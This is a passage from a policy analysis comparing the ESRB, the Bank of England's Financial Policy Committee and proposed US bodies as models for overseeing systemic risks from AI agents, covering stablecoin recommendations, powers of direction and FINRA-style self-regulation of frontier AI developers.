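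The ESRB's *Recommendation on third-country multi-issuer stablecoin schemes* (2025) asks the European Commission to treat these schemes as not permitted under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). MiCA does not explicitly cover them, and national regulators disagree about whether it permits them. If the Commission disagrees with the ESRB, the ESRB asks it to introduce safeguards, including a test of whether foreign rules are as strict as the EU's and agreements with foreign supervisors. The Commission had until the end of 2025 to act on the first request, according to Finadium's *ESRB calls for more regs on crypto and stablecoin issuance*. The ESRB wants most of the safeguards in place by the end of 2026 and the rest a year later.

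The Commission does not appear to have published a formal reply. Six crypto industry associations asked it to confirm that joint issuance is allowed in principle. Howcroft, reporting for Reuters, quotes a Commission spokesperson describing MiCA as "robust and proportionate". In *EU third country stablecoin multi issuance schemes under MiCAR*, the law firm Reed Smith took the Commission's press statements to mean that it did not want to prohibit the schemes.

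The European Parliament has since taken a similar view, voting 390 to 86 in 2026 for a report that would give joint issuance a sound legal basis, with safeguards, according to Ledger Insights' *EU Parliament backs stablecoin multi-issuance, dismissing ban proposal*. The report is not law, but it makes a ban look unlikely. The ECB still wants stricter regulation, as Euronews' *ECB calls for tougher EU crypto rules and curbs on dollar stablecoins* (2026) shows.

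The ECB and the Commission had disagreed about multi-issuance stablecoins before the ESRB made its recommendation. In *Multi-issuance stablecoins and MiCA's first real credibility test*, Arnal (2025) writes that the ECB was worried about financial soundness and European sovereignty, while the Commission preferred a narrow administrative approach. The ECB proposed the recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Ledger Insights' *EU Systemic Risk Board recommends banning multi issuance stablecoins*. National regulators backed it too, but the Commission could easily see it as a restatement of the ECB's existing position.

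The board has not yet graded the result. The recommendation includes safeguards as a fallback, so the Commission could reject the ban, adopt the safeguards and perhaps still earn a good grade.

### Does publicity make authorities comply?

The High-Level Group believes that the grades understate the ESRB's influence. Authorities may act early to avoid the embarrassment of a recommendation, and compliance reports don't record such action. A recommendation can also help an authority that wants to act but faces political opposition at home, much as FSOC's proposal on money market funds helped the SEC's chair.

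Sceptics can reply that addressees comply when they already agree. Many addressees are members of the board, so they help to shape the recommendations they later receive. The board may also avoid asking for things that it expects addressees to refuse. If so, a high compliance rate mainly shows that the board is good at choosing requests that addressees will accept. Early action can't settle the argument, because outsiders can see neither that action nor the recommendations that the board considered and dropped.

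The Group's own figures also suggest that the board gets little publicity. Its quarterly press releases averaged 354 outside views, and its annual report for 2022 got 294 in a year. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* of May 2024 got 7,077 in about five months. These counts leave out visitors who refused cookies, so the true numbers are higher, but few members of the public can be following the board's work. Any pressure must come mostly from other regulators, ministers and members of the European Parliament.

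The housing case is better evidence for the Group's view, since some governments presumably tightened more than they wanted to. The stablecoin case supports the sceptics, because the Commission disagreed beforehand and has shown little sign of changing its mind. Disputes over AI agents seem likely to resemble the stablecoin case more often, because they too would involve a fast-growing industry, unclear law and authorities keen not to discourage investment.

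### What the 2024 review found

Persuasion also depends on convincing analysis, and the High-Level Group found weaknesses in the ESRB's. The ESRB rates risks yellow, orange or red, but it has no clear rules for moving a risk between colours, and the ratings hardly changed between 2018 and mid-2024. The Group noted that the colour-coded terrorism alerts once used in the United States changed nearly twice as often. It suspected that members' fear of missing a risk makes the list too long, and that their wish for consensus weakens assessments to what every member can accept. Critics say much the same of FSOC.

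The Group wanted assessments to rely more on agreed indicators and thresholds. It also wanted the ESRB to develop a stress test of the whole financial system, to show how a shock would spread between banks, funds and insurers. A comparable test for AI agents might simulate the failure of a widely used model and trace which services stop.

Access to data is another problem. When the ESRB wants data on individual banks or insurers from the European Supervisory Authorities, it has to explain why. They have always supplied the data eventually, but the process is slow. During the market turmoil of March 2020 and March 2023, the ESRB could not properly assess how risks on the two sides of banks' and insurers' balance sheets interacted. The Group therefore asked for a change in the law to make data sharing immediate and automatic.

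Besides being faster, automatic sharing means a supervisor doesn't have to justify each request, which it can do only if it already knows roughly where the danger is. With AI agents, most of the supervisor's work is finding out where to look, because agents may share a model without their owners knowing it.

The Group proposed that the board publish a short report on systemic risk twice a year. It also proposed more public appearances by the board's first vice-chair, who is easier to distinguish from the ECB than the board's chair is.

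Some changes have followed. In June 2025 the General Board prioritised better risk assessment and a system-wide approach to policy. According to its annual report, the ESRB is building the stress test on an existing ECB model and had reorganised its committees by March 2026 to match the new priorities. In December 2025 it also proposed ending or reducing its part in about 30 of the roughly 90 tasks that other EU laws assign to it, which it expected to free only about two full-time staff. Progress on data is harder to see, since automatic sharing needs legislation. A joint report with the ECB in early 2026 still listed fragmented access to data among the difficulties.

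### What the ESRB could do about AI

Cecchetti and colleagues conclude in their December 2025 report that existing tools can probably keep the financial system resilient as AI spreads, provided authorities adjust them. Their main proposals are below, along with the bodies that would have to act. The report names some of these bodies, and the others are inferred from who holds the relevant powers today.

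| Proposal | Who would have to act |
|---|---|
| Adjust capital and liquidity requirements to AI's speed and scale | EU legislators and banking regulators |
| Require more capital from a bank that uses AI imprudently | The bank's supervisor |
| Make wider use of circuit breakers, which halt trading after sharp price moves | Market regulators and exchanges |
| Update the rules on insider trading and market abuse | EU legislators and market regulators |
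| Prepare to lend to more kinds of institution, and faster | Central banks |
| Label financial products that use AI | Conduct regulators |
| Give AI providers a financial stake in the outcome | Legislators, once liability is clear |
| Require institutions that use AI to understand its risks | Legislators and financial supervisors |
| Give supervisors more skilled staff and their own AI systems, and pool resources | Governments and supervisors |

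The ESRB could recommend any of these measures but carry out almost none of them. Its own powers are mostly analytical. For example, it writes the adverse scenarios that the EU's securities agency uses in stress tests of money market funds and clearing houses, so it could write one in which many firms' agents fail together. It could also help supervisors share expertise. So far it has published no recommendation on AI, and the newest recommendation on its public list is the one on stablecoins.

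The proposals are also weakest against the greatest dangers that agents pose. Cecchetti and colleagues concede that dependence on a few AI providers and the similarity of their models may require "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework".

Those providers are mostly outside financial supervisors' remit, with one partial exception. Since 2025 the ESRB has taken part in a forum that advises the European Supervisory Authorities on which technology suppliers are critical to finance and so fall under their oversight. But Cecchetti and colleagues note that this oversight, under DORA, covers only the suppliers' cloud services and does not address systemic risks that the suppliers themselves create. A company that sells both cloud computing and AI models could therefore be overseen only for its cloud computing. To close that gap, the ESRB would have to ask the Commission to propose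 a new law, and the Commission could again decline.

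## What does the Bank of England committee's power of direction add?

Britain's two main financial regulators must follow directions from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), whereas the European Commission can decline the ESRB's request on stablecoins. But the FPC's power is narrower than it sounds, and the committee has seldom used it.

Britain chose this design after trying something closer to a council. Before 2008 the Treasury, the Bank and the Financial Services Authority, then the main regulator, shared responsibility for systemic risk under a memorandum of understanding. The House of Commons Treasury Committee judged in *Financial Services Bill* (2012) that this arrangement had failed both before and during the financial crisis. The government replaced the Financial Services Authority with two regulators, and the FPC can give instructions to both. The Prudential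 Regulation Authority (PRA), now part of the Bank, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct and the soundness of the remaining firms.

### Thirteen members, twelve votes

The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page lists thirteen members. Six work for the Bank: the Governor, who chairs the committee, four deputy governors and the executive director for financial stability strategy and risk. Five are outsiders with experience in finance, academia or policymaking abroad. The last two are the FCA's chief executive and a Treasury official, who has no vote.

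One of the deputy governors is responsible for the PRA, so the heads of both regulators help decide what the committee tells them to do. Their staff also contribute to its briefings, and supervisors can share what they learn about particular banks with the committee without the formal requests that slow down the ESRB.

The committee must meet at least four times a year, and the Governor can call a meeting at any time on reasonable notice. The chair must seek consensus. If that fails, the members vote, and the chair has a casting vote. No decision had needed a vote by September 2024, according to *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024), which the Bank itself published.

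### Four levels of power

The FPC's powers range from setting a requirement for banks itself to making requests that nobody has to answer.

| Power | Who receives it | What the recipient must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the countercyclical capital buffer | Banks, building societies and large investment firms | Hold the extra capital | Cut to 0% in the pandemic, now 2% |
| Direction | PRA and FCA | Comply as soon as reasonably practicable | Leverage ratio |
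| Comply-or-explain recommendation | PRA and FCA | Comply or give reasons | Limit on high loan-to-income mortgages |
| General recommendation | Anyone else, including the Treasury and the Bank | Nothing | Pension funds' investments |

The countercyclical buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times and can run down in bad ones. The committee reviews it every quarter. When the pandemic hit, it cut the rate to zero with immediate effect so that banks could keep lending. It can act that quickly mainly when loosening, because banks normally get a year's notice of an increase. A supervisor of AI agents would more often need to tighten a limit overnight, such as the amount an agent may pay out without human approval.

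Bennett and colleagues count 24 FPC recommendations between 2013 and September 2024, and another 25 from an interim committee in 2011 and 2012. The FPC also uses publicity. Before Britain left the European Union, the FPC kept a public checklist of what the government and firms still had to do to avoid disrupting financial services.

### What section 9H allows

The power of direction comes from section 9H of the Bank of England Act 1998, *Directions to FCA or PRA requiring macro-prudential measures*. Under this section, the FPC can require either regulator to make a class of regulated firms implement a "macro-prudential measure". There are four main limits:

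- The measure must be one that the Treasury has prescribed by order, normally with the prior approval of both Houses of Parliament.
- The direction can cover all regulated firms or a described group of them, but it cannot single out a named firm.
- The committee cannot fix the means or the deadline. It can only recommend them, on a comply-or-explain basis if it wishes.
- The committee cannot require a regulator to do anything that the regulator has no power to do.

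The third limit leaves important decisions to the regulator. According to the explanatory notes to the *Financial Services Act 2012*, which created the power, the regulator decides whether to write general rules or impose requirements on individual firms, and whether to consult first. It must still act as soon as reasonably practicable and report to the committee on its progress.

A direction can also help a regulator justify a rule without adding to its powers. The PRA may make a rule only if the rule serves the PRA's own objectives, but according to the notes, it may take the FPC's direction into account when deciding whether the rule does so. That might help the PRA if a firm challenged the rule in court, as MetLife challenged its designation in the United States.

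The Act also has an emergency route. In urgent cases the Treasury has to consult only the Governor, and its order takes effect at once, though it lapses unless both Houses approve it within 28 sitting days. The order can waive the regulator's usual duty to consult on new rules, and the FPC can give its direction before it has published a policy on how it will use the power. In principle, the government could create a new type of direction and the committee could use it within days. This route is worth close study for anyone drafting a law on AI agents, because it removes the steps that cause most of the delay in ordinary regulation. The fourth limit still applies, so a regulator with no power over a company does not gain any in an emergency.

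### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, without adjusting for their risk. It is a backstop in case the models that measure risk are wrong. The FPC gained the power to direct the PRA on this ratio in 2015 and used it that July. Bennett and colleagues report that by September 2024 the committee had never used its other powers of direction, which cover capital for lending to particular sectors and limits on mortgages.

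The minimum leverage ratio is now 3.25%, not counting money that banks keep at central banks. A bank with exposures of £100 billion therefore needs at least £3.25 billion of capital, plus buffers. One of those buffers is set at 35% of the countercyclical buffer. In 2019 the FPC decided to raise the normal level of the countercyclical buffer from 1% to 2%, and the authorities reduced other capital requirements to compensate but did not adjust the leverage ratio to match. For a bank that lends only in Britain, this leverage buffer was therefore unintentionally set to double from 0.35% to 0.7% of exposures.

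The FPC and the PRA announced in July 2026 that they would consult on a correction. They want to abolish the linked buffer, cut the minimum to 3% and add a separate buffer of 0.25% that the committee could release in a crisis. They also want larger leverage buffers for systemically important banks, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *BoE's FPC and UK PRA propose to modernise the bank capital framework*. The overall requirement would fall by around 0.2 percentage points, according to FStech's *Bank of England plans to ease bank capital requirements*, which also reports concern within the committee that the changes could increase risks in financial markets.

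A binding requirement gets compliance, but it can also stay wrong for years. The proposed correction came seven years after the 2019 decision. AI models change far faster than bank balance sheets, so any limit on AI agents would probably need an end date, like the one section 9H lets the committee set for a direction.

The idea behind the leverage ratio, a crude limit that does not depend on measuring risk correctly, may apply to AI agents better than the number itself. For example, a cap on the total value that a bank's agents can move in an hour would still work if the bank's tests of those agents were wrong.

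### The mortgage limit

The FPC's best-known intervention was only a recommendation. In June 2014 it recommended that no more than 15% of a lender's new residential mortgages should be worth 4.5 or more times the borrower's income. The PRA wrote rules to apply the limit, and the FCA issued general guidance.

The committee has adjusted its mortgage policy twice since. In 2022, after a review and a consultation, it withdrew a companion measure because it thought the 15% limit and the FCA's own rules would be enough. In July 2025 it recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15% as long as the whole market stayed within the limit. This fits the purpose of macroprudential policy, since the danger comes from the total amount of risky lending.

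Dependence on one AI model could work in a similar way. A few firms might rely heavily on a popular model without much danger if most of their competitors did not. But mortgage lenders already report their loans to regulators in a standard form, whereas no authority has comparable figures on which models firms' agents use.

### The pension funds

In 2022 the danger came from firms outside the committee's power of direction. Many British pension funds used liability-driven investment (LDI), which often involved borrowing to buy government bonds (gilts) so that the funds' assets would move in line with the pensions they owed. When gilt prices fell sharply that September, the funds had to find more collateral, so they sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. Trading agents that all follow the same reasonable strategy pose a similar danger.

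The FPC recommended that the Bank act to restore order in the gilt market, and the Bank bought gilts. Making the funds safer was harder because section 9H covers only the PRA and the FCA, while The Pensions Regulator oversees pension schemes and some of the work depended on regulators abroad. The FPC therefore recommended that The Pensions Regulator act, in coordination with the FCA and overseas authorities, to keep the funds resilient to higher interest rates. In March 2023 it also recommended that The Pensions Regulator's remit include financial stability.

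By June 2024 the committee had seen enough progress to close two of its recommendations on LDI. In its July 2026 report, the Bank of England says the greater resilience of LDI funds is part of the reason markets coped well with volatility after the start of the conflict in the Middle East.

The recommendations seem to have worked without legal force, but they came after a crisis had shown everyone the danger. It is much less clear whether The Pensions Regulator would have acted on the same request a year earlier, when the strategy still looked safe and changing it would have cost pension schemes money. Regulators of hospitals or power companies would be in that earlier position if a committee asked them to limit AI agents before anything had gone wrong.

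### Does an unused power still matter?

A regulator has little to gain from refusing an FPC recommendation if it expects a direction on the same subject to follow. The power of direction may therefore matter mostly because regulators know the committee could use it. The committee has relied on recommendations far more than on directions, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

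The mortgage case is ambiguous. The FPC had no power of direction over mortgages in June 2014, and the regulators complied anyway. But George Osborne, then Chancellor, had announced earlier that month that he would give it one, so they may have expected that they would soon have to comply. In the pension case, the FPC could not have directed The Pensions Regulator at all.

Another explanation is that the FPC and the PRA belong to the same institution and share a deputy governor, so they probably settle serious disagreements before the FPC makes a formal recommendation. If that is the main reason for the FPC's success, the power of direction has added little within the Bank. But the regulators of medicines, energy and communications would have no such ties to an AI committee, and their own priorities would often conflict with its requests. A committee for AI agents would probably need the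 power more than the FPC does and have to use it more often.

### Objections to the design

The Treasury Committee objected in 2012 that the reforms concentrated regulatory responsibility in the Bank. It also thought the Bank's governance fell well short of what a modern institution needs. It feared that a committee with a majority of Bank executives would be prone to "groupthink", and it asked for a majority of outsiders instead.

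The government did only part of this. In his annual letter to the Governor, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee*, Osborne (2016) explained that a new law would add a deputy governor to the FPC and one more external member to keep the balance. Bank executives now hold six of the twelve votes, so they no longer have a majority, but the Governor's casting vote would let them win a tie. The members have decided by consensus, so the number of votes may matter less than the source of their information, and much of the committee's analysis comes from one directorate of the Bank.

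Defenders of the committee can point to the published record of each policy meeting, the twice-yearly *Financial Stability Report* and the members' regular appearances before MPs. They can also argue that the committee works because it concentrates responsibility, since dividing responsibility among three bodies had failed before 2008. This argument seems right for finance, where one central bank has long had most of the relevant knowledge. No institution has comparable knowledge of AI agents across the whole economy, so it is not obvious which one should host such a committee.

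Another objection is that the FPC can give directions only with tools that the Treasury has chosen, and a government that wants growth may refuse to supply a tool that could slow a favoured industry. The Treasury also sends the FPC recommendations at least once a year. Osborne asked the committee to consider London's position as a financial centre, where practical and relevant, when weighing the costs and benefits of its policies.

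The main reply is that elected politicians should control powers that affect so many people. A limit on mortgages affects who can buy a home, and in 2012 the MPs wanted Parliament to examine the tools more closely. The committee can also ask the Treasury for new tools. The Treasury granted the powers over leverage and residential mortgages in 2015 and later extended the mortgage powers to landlords' loans. But these powers all cover banking and followed a banking crisis. Governments are competing for AI investment and have had no comparable AI disaster, so Treasury control is probably the more serious of the two objections.

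### The committee's work on AI

The FPC set out its approach to AI in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025, which covered four sources of risk: the use of AI in the main financial decisions of banks and insurers, its use in markets, reliance on outside AI suppliers, and cyberattacks that use AI. In early 2026 the FPC reassessed these risks and judged that they were likely to increase. It also identified payments and trading as areas where more autonomous systems could matter for financial stability.

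By then the Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected the accusation in a letter that MPs published in April 2026. She pointed to scenario analysis and simulations, including tests of whether AI agents would follow one another in markets, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Constantin's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reported that in June she suggested trading agents might need new regulation if they could react in unison.

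One of the simulations, Project Logos, is a joint effort with the London centre of the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub. In it, agents based on large language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, so that central banks can observe how the agents behave together. Bank of England staff are also looking more closely at agents in payments and trading. In its July 2026 report, the Bank notes that trading firms still use systems with greater autonomy mainly for research, coding help and surveillance. It asks whether regulators have the "visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms" to contain these systems' collective behaviour if firms come to rely on them for trading decisions.

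The committee's most urgent concern in 2026 was cybersecurity. Advanced models can find weaknesses in software faster than firms can fix them, and hurried fixes can cause failures. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), members endorsed a joint statement from the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury on how firms should prepare. The Bank is also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.

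In November the FPC considered what could happen when many agents react to the same information. Business Quarter reports that the committee was concerned that agents could move deposits and investments so fast that banks and regulators would have less time to respond, even if every agent worked as intended. The committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. It also raised the unsettled questions of who is liable, and who compensates customers, when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

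The FPC appears to have issued no direction or formal recommendation on AI agents. That is defensible while agents play a small part in systemically important functions, and the research may show which measures would help. But none of the measures the Treasury has prescribed deals with AI. Unless the government used the emergency route, the FPC would need a new order and Parliament's approval before it could give a direction on agents.

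### What a direction could do about AI agents

Suppose the FPC concluded that too many banks relied on the same model for their payment agents. It could ask the Treasury to prescribe a measure, such as a requirement to keep a second model ready. Once Parliament had approved the order, the committee could direct the PRA to apply the measure to all large banks. The PRA would choose how to apply it, and the banks would have to comply.

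A direction could set a recovery time instead of a capital requirement. The FPC already has an "impact tolerance" for cyber incidents, the time within which the financial system should be able to resume payments after a disruption. A version for AI could require banks to restore essential payments within a set number of hours of losing their agents. Supervisors could test this without agreeing on a single measure of the harm agents cause. For trading agents, the FPC could direct the FCA, which regulates investment exchanges, to require exchanges to halt trading sooner when prices move sharply.

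None of these directions would apply to the company that supplies the model, unless it was a regulated financial firm. This is a large gap, because British financial firms depend heavily on outside suppliers. Third-party AI is present in 53% of the systems that matter most to them, according to the Bank and FCA survey reported in Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The Bank of England acknowledges that how quickly the industry finds and fixes software weaknesses depends partly on AI developers and other companies outside financial regulation. Britain's separate regime for critical third parties could cover some of these suppliers, but a direction does not bring any others under it.

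The boundary is also uncertain for companies that offer agents directly to the public. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), some of their products may need authorisation at launch, while others may come within the scope of regulation as they develop. Until a company needs authorisation, the FPC can't limit the company's agents by directing the FCA.

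The FPC could press banks to demand changes from their suppliers, which might work if enough large customers asked for the same changes. It could also recommend that the Treasury bring more activities under financial regulation, but the Treasury could refuse. An AI committee with the same powers would face the same limits in every sector. Even if it could direct ten regulators, it could not make a model provider change its model unless Parliament had already given one of those regulators power over that provider.

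## What kinds of dedicated AI body have been proposed?

The simplest argument for a dedicated AI body is that it could have power over model providers from the start. In April 2024, a bipartisan group of US senators led by Mitt Romney proposed federal oversight of extreme AI risks and said a new coordinating body, an existing department or a new agency could carry it out.

Plans had become much more detailed by 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary of a September bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes a cabinet-level department. Others prefer a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the SEC supervises. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published such a plan in July, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop another. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*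 (Thomas, 2026) gives the most complete design, using "frontier" to mean the most advanced models.

| | Department of AI | Hassabis plan | Bessent plan | Thomas's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Cabinet department | Industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | Independent regulator reporting to the SEC | Non-profit self-regulatory organisation under a federal agency |
| Leadership | A secretary, with an expert advisory board | Independent technical experts | Not public | A board with an independent majority |
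| What it could order | Block development or release, and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities | Tests before release, voluntary at first | Not settled | Tests, audits and closer monitoring |
| Whom it would cover | Anyone developing or deploying advanced AI | Developers of frontier models | Leading AI developers | Developers of models above a set training size |
| Who would pay | Presumably taxpayers | The AI industry | Not settled | Companies that supply computing power |
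| Status in December 2026 | In Congress, not law | A proposal | Related executive order stalled | A proposal |

### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". The term covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until the new department wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

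The department would have far greater powers than the financial councils. AI companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The secretary could also decide what counts as "advanced" AI and change the threshold as the technology develops. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

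The bill's most obvious weakness is the breadth of its ban. It would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction, and "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models could already automate such research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems that leading companies are developing now. It also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

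The sponsors might not mind the first objection, since they want leading companies to stop. But if nearly every leading developer is breaking the law, the department has to choose which to pursue first, and that company could complain of being singled out, as the insurers that FSOC designated did. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thinks it might win some Republican support.

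When the bill appeared, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won a majority in the next Congress, though Wilkins notes that the party's moderates may not support it. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. If it passed, President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could veto it.

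Another bill would create a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. Representative Luz Rivas introduced it on 15 June 2026, and it went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, according to wtfvote.us' *To establish the Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AIP's legislative tracker entry, *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors.

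Orynbayev (2026), in *We need a Department of AI*, proposes a department without a ban. It would set a risk-based framework before companies release models, then audit the companies and fine them where necessary. Orynbayev, who was deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan during the 2008 financial crisis, worries that another serious AI incident could drive investors out of the companies on which American growth depends. He also thinks permanent staff who work closely with AI companies could draft rules faster. That seems plausible for technical rules, but Congress would still have to pass any new laws.

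### The industry-funded plans

Hassabis wants AI companies to pay for the experts and computing power that a standards body would need. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by Claims Journal. In Google's version, as described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit frontier models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and then, once the process had proved effective, as a condition of deploying a model in the United States.

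The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX, often bitter rivals, praised the plan. Their support would make such a body much easier to start, but it could also mean that they do not expect it to constrain them much.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing the one Bessent had helped develop. AI companies had complained about the government's improvised restrictions on new models, and Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks. The plan would have given both industries a larger say in setting safety standards. Bessent chairs FSOC, but the council had no reported role in the plan.

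The report left open how the body would test models, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. Thomas acknowledges that the SEC has unmatched experience of supervising self-regulatory organisations, but points out that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

The administration later circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies producing the most advanced models. The order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 25 September Trump announced that Bessent would stay at the Treasury and not become his "AI czar". Trump planned to appoint an AI adviser and create an "AI force" but gave no details of either, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not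 be his AI czar* (2026). Hassabis had hoped a standards body would be operating before the end of the year, but by early December there was no public sign of one.

Even a signed order would have had limited force if, as Thomas thinks, only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. He suggests that, until Congress acts, the President use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust claims. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the resulting standards. That would put pressure on companies that want federal contracts but very little on others.

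### How a private body's rules become law

Congress has used self-regulatory organisations in securities, futures trading, electricity and horse racing. Their rules have the force of law because a statute requires firms to obey them and a government agency controls what goes into them. In Thomas's version, a rule for AI developers would take effect as follows:

1. Congress passes a law that makes frontier developers subject to the organisation's rules and names a government agency as its supervisor.
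2. The organisation's technical staff draft a rule. They may do this on their own initiative, or because the supervisor has requested a rule on a particular topic by a deadline.
3. The organisation's board approves the draft.
4. The supervisor approves the rule or sends it back. The rule cannot take effect without this approval.
5. If the organisation does not respond adequately to a request, the supervisor puts its own rule in place.

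The fourth step is a constitutional requirement. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body's rules cannot bind anyone until the government has approved them. Some courts have suggested that the supervisor must also be able to edit the rules. The SEC can edit the rules of the organisations it supervises, though it rarely does.

The fifth step is meant to stop an industry body from writing only the minimum set of rules. Thomas models the request on a power of the federal energy regulator, which can order the electricity industry's reliability organisation to propose a standard on a given subject. That regulator cannot impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate, so Thomas adds a power like the SEC's to change the rules directly.

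This is much stronger than the "comply or explain" process FSOC and the ESRB use, because a refusal would lead to a rule the industry did not write. The Bank of England's committee may benefit in a similar way from powers it seldom uses. But the threat works only if developers believe the supervisor has enough expertise to write a workable rule. A supervisor with few technical staff might have to accept whatever the organisation offered.

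Enforcement would mostly consist of examinations. Staff would audit how a developer selects data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Even models used only internally would have to pass safety tests. The organisation could require extra tests or stricter monitoring, while the supervisor would handle large fines and the suspension of models already in use. A company could appeal to the organisation's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

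Thomas expects developers to favour enforcement because each rule burdens some of them more than others, so some company will always want its rivals examined. That incentive may be weak when the organisation has only a handful of members and each expects to be examined next. His second safeguard is that the supervisor could punish the organisation for failing to enforce its rules.

### Who would be covered, and who would pay

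The bodies modelled on FINRA need a definition of a frontier developer. Thomas would start with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market met when he wrote in July 2026. The supervisor would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test, because training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. It could also designate individual companies that had plainly organised themselves to avoid the rules. Established companies would have reason to lobby over the threshold.

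Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them or sit on the board. The rules would be harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Thomas suggests that the supervisor keep a register of open-weight models that have passed safety tests, and that companies use only those. A company deploying one would have to certify that it had not weakened the model's safeguards.

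Industry funding is the most contested part of these plans. The Council on Foreign Relations compares it with the way companies pay credit-rating agencies to rate their own debt, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 crisis. It proposes separating the task of defining what counts as "safe" from that of testing models. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the definitions, while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment.

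Thomas would instead charge companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. No single developer could then threaten to withhold a large share of the budget, and the charge would also cover foreign and open-weight models run on American computers. It would do more to limit the power of any one company than the influence of the whole industry. Many of the largest suppliers of computing power also develop AI or invest in companies that do, so suppliers and developers would often have the same interests.

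Thomas wants independent members to hold a majority on the AI body's board similar to that on FINRA's, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Developers would elect the industry members together, so that no company had a guaranteed seat. New independent members would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent members.

This arrangement should keep out candidates whom either group finds unacceptable, but industry members could also use it to block anyone with a record of confronting the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations describes another danger, "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and shift the board away from public priorities.

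### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

One argument for a separate agency was that Congress could protect its leaders from being dismissed by the President. From 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to stop presidents from dismissing members of certain commissions without good cause. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from one of these commissions, the Federal Trade Commission. Thomas writes that since the ruling the President can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. He concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to choose one agency over another as supervisor, and that the choice should depend on expertise and institutional fit.

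The ruling does little to weaken the Sanders and Casar plan, because the President can always fire a cabinet secretary at will. It does more to weaken proposals for an independent AI commission, which would lose much of its advantage over an ordinary department. The ruling doesn't strengthen the case for a council either, because FSOC includes the heads of several independent commissions, who are more exposed to presidential pressure than Congress intended.

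Thomas sees the self-regulatory organisation as a way to recover some independence. Its board would belong to a private non-profit, so the President could not dismiss the members. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. But the President would still control the supervisor, which could veto candidates for the board, reject the organisation's budget and rewrite its rules. To limit this power, Thomas wants the law to limit which subjects' rules the supervisor may edit, require it to give reasons and allow disputes to go to court. A hostile supervisor would therefore need more time and more public justification to change policy than a department under a new secretary, but it could still block new rules by refusing to approve them.

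### Building on an existing body

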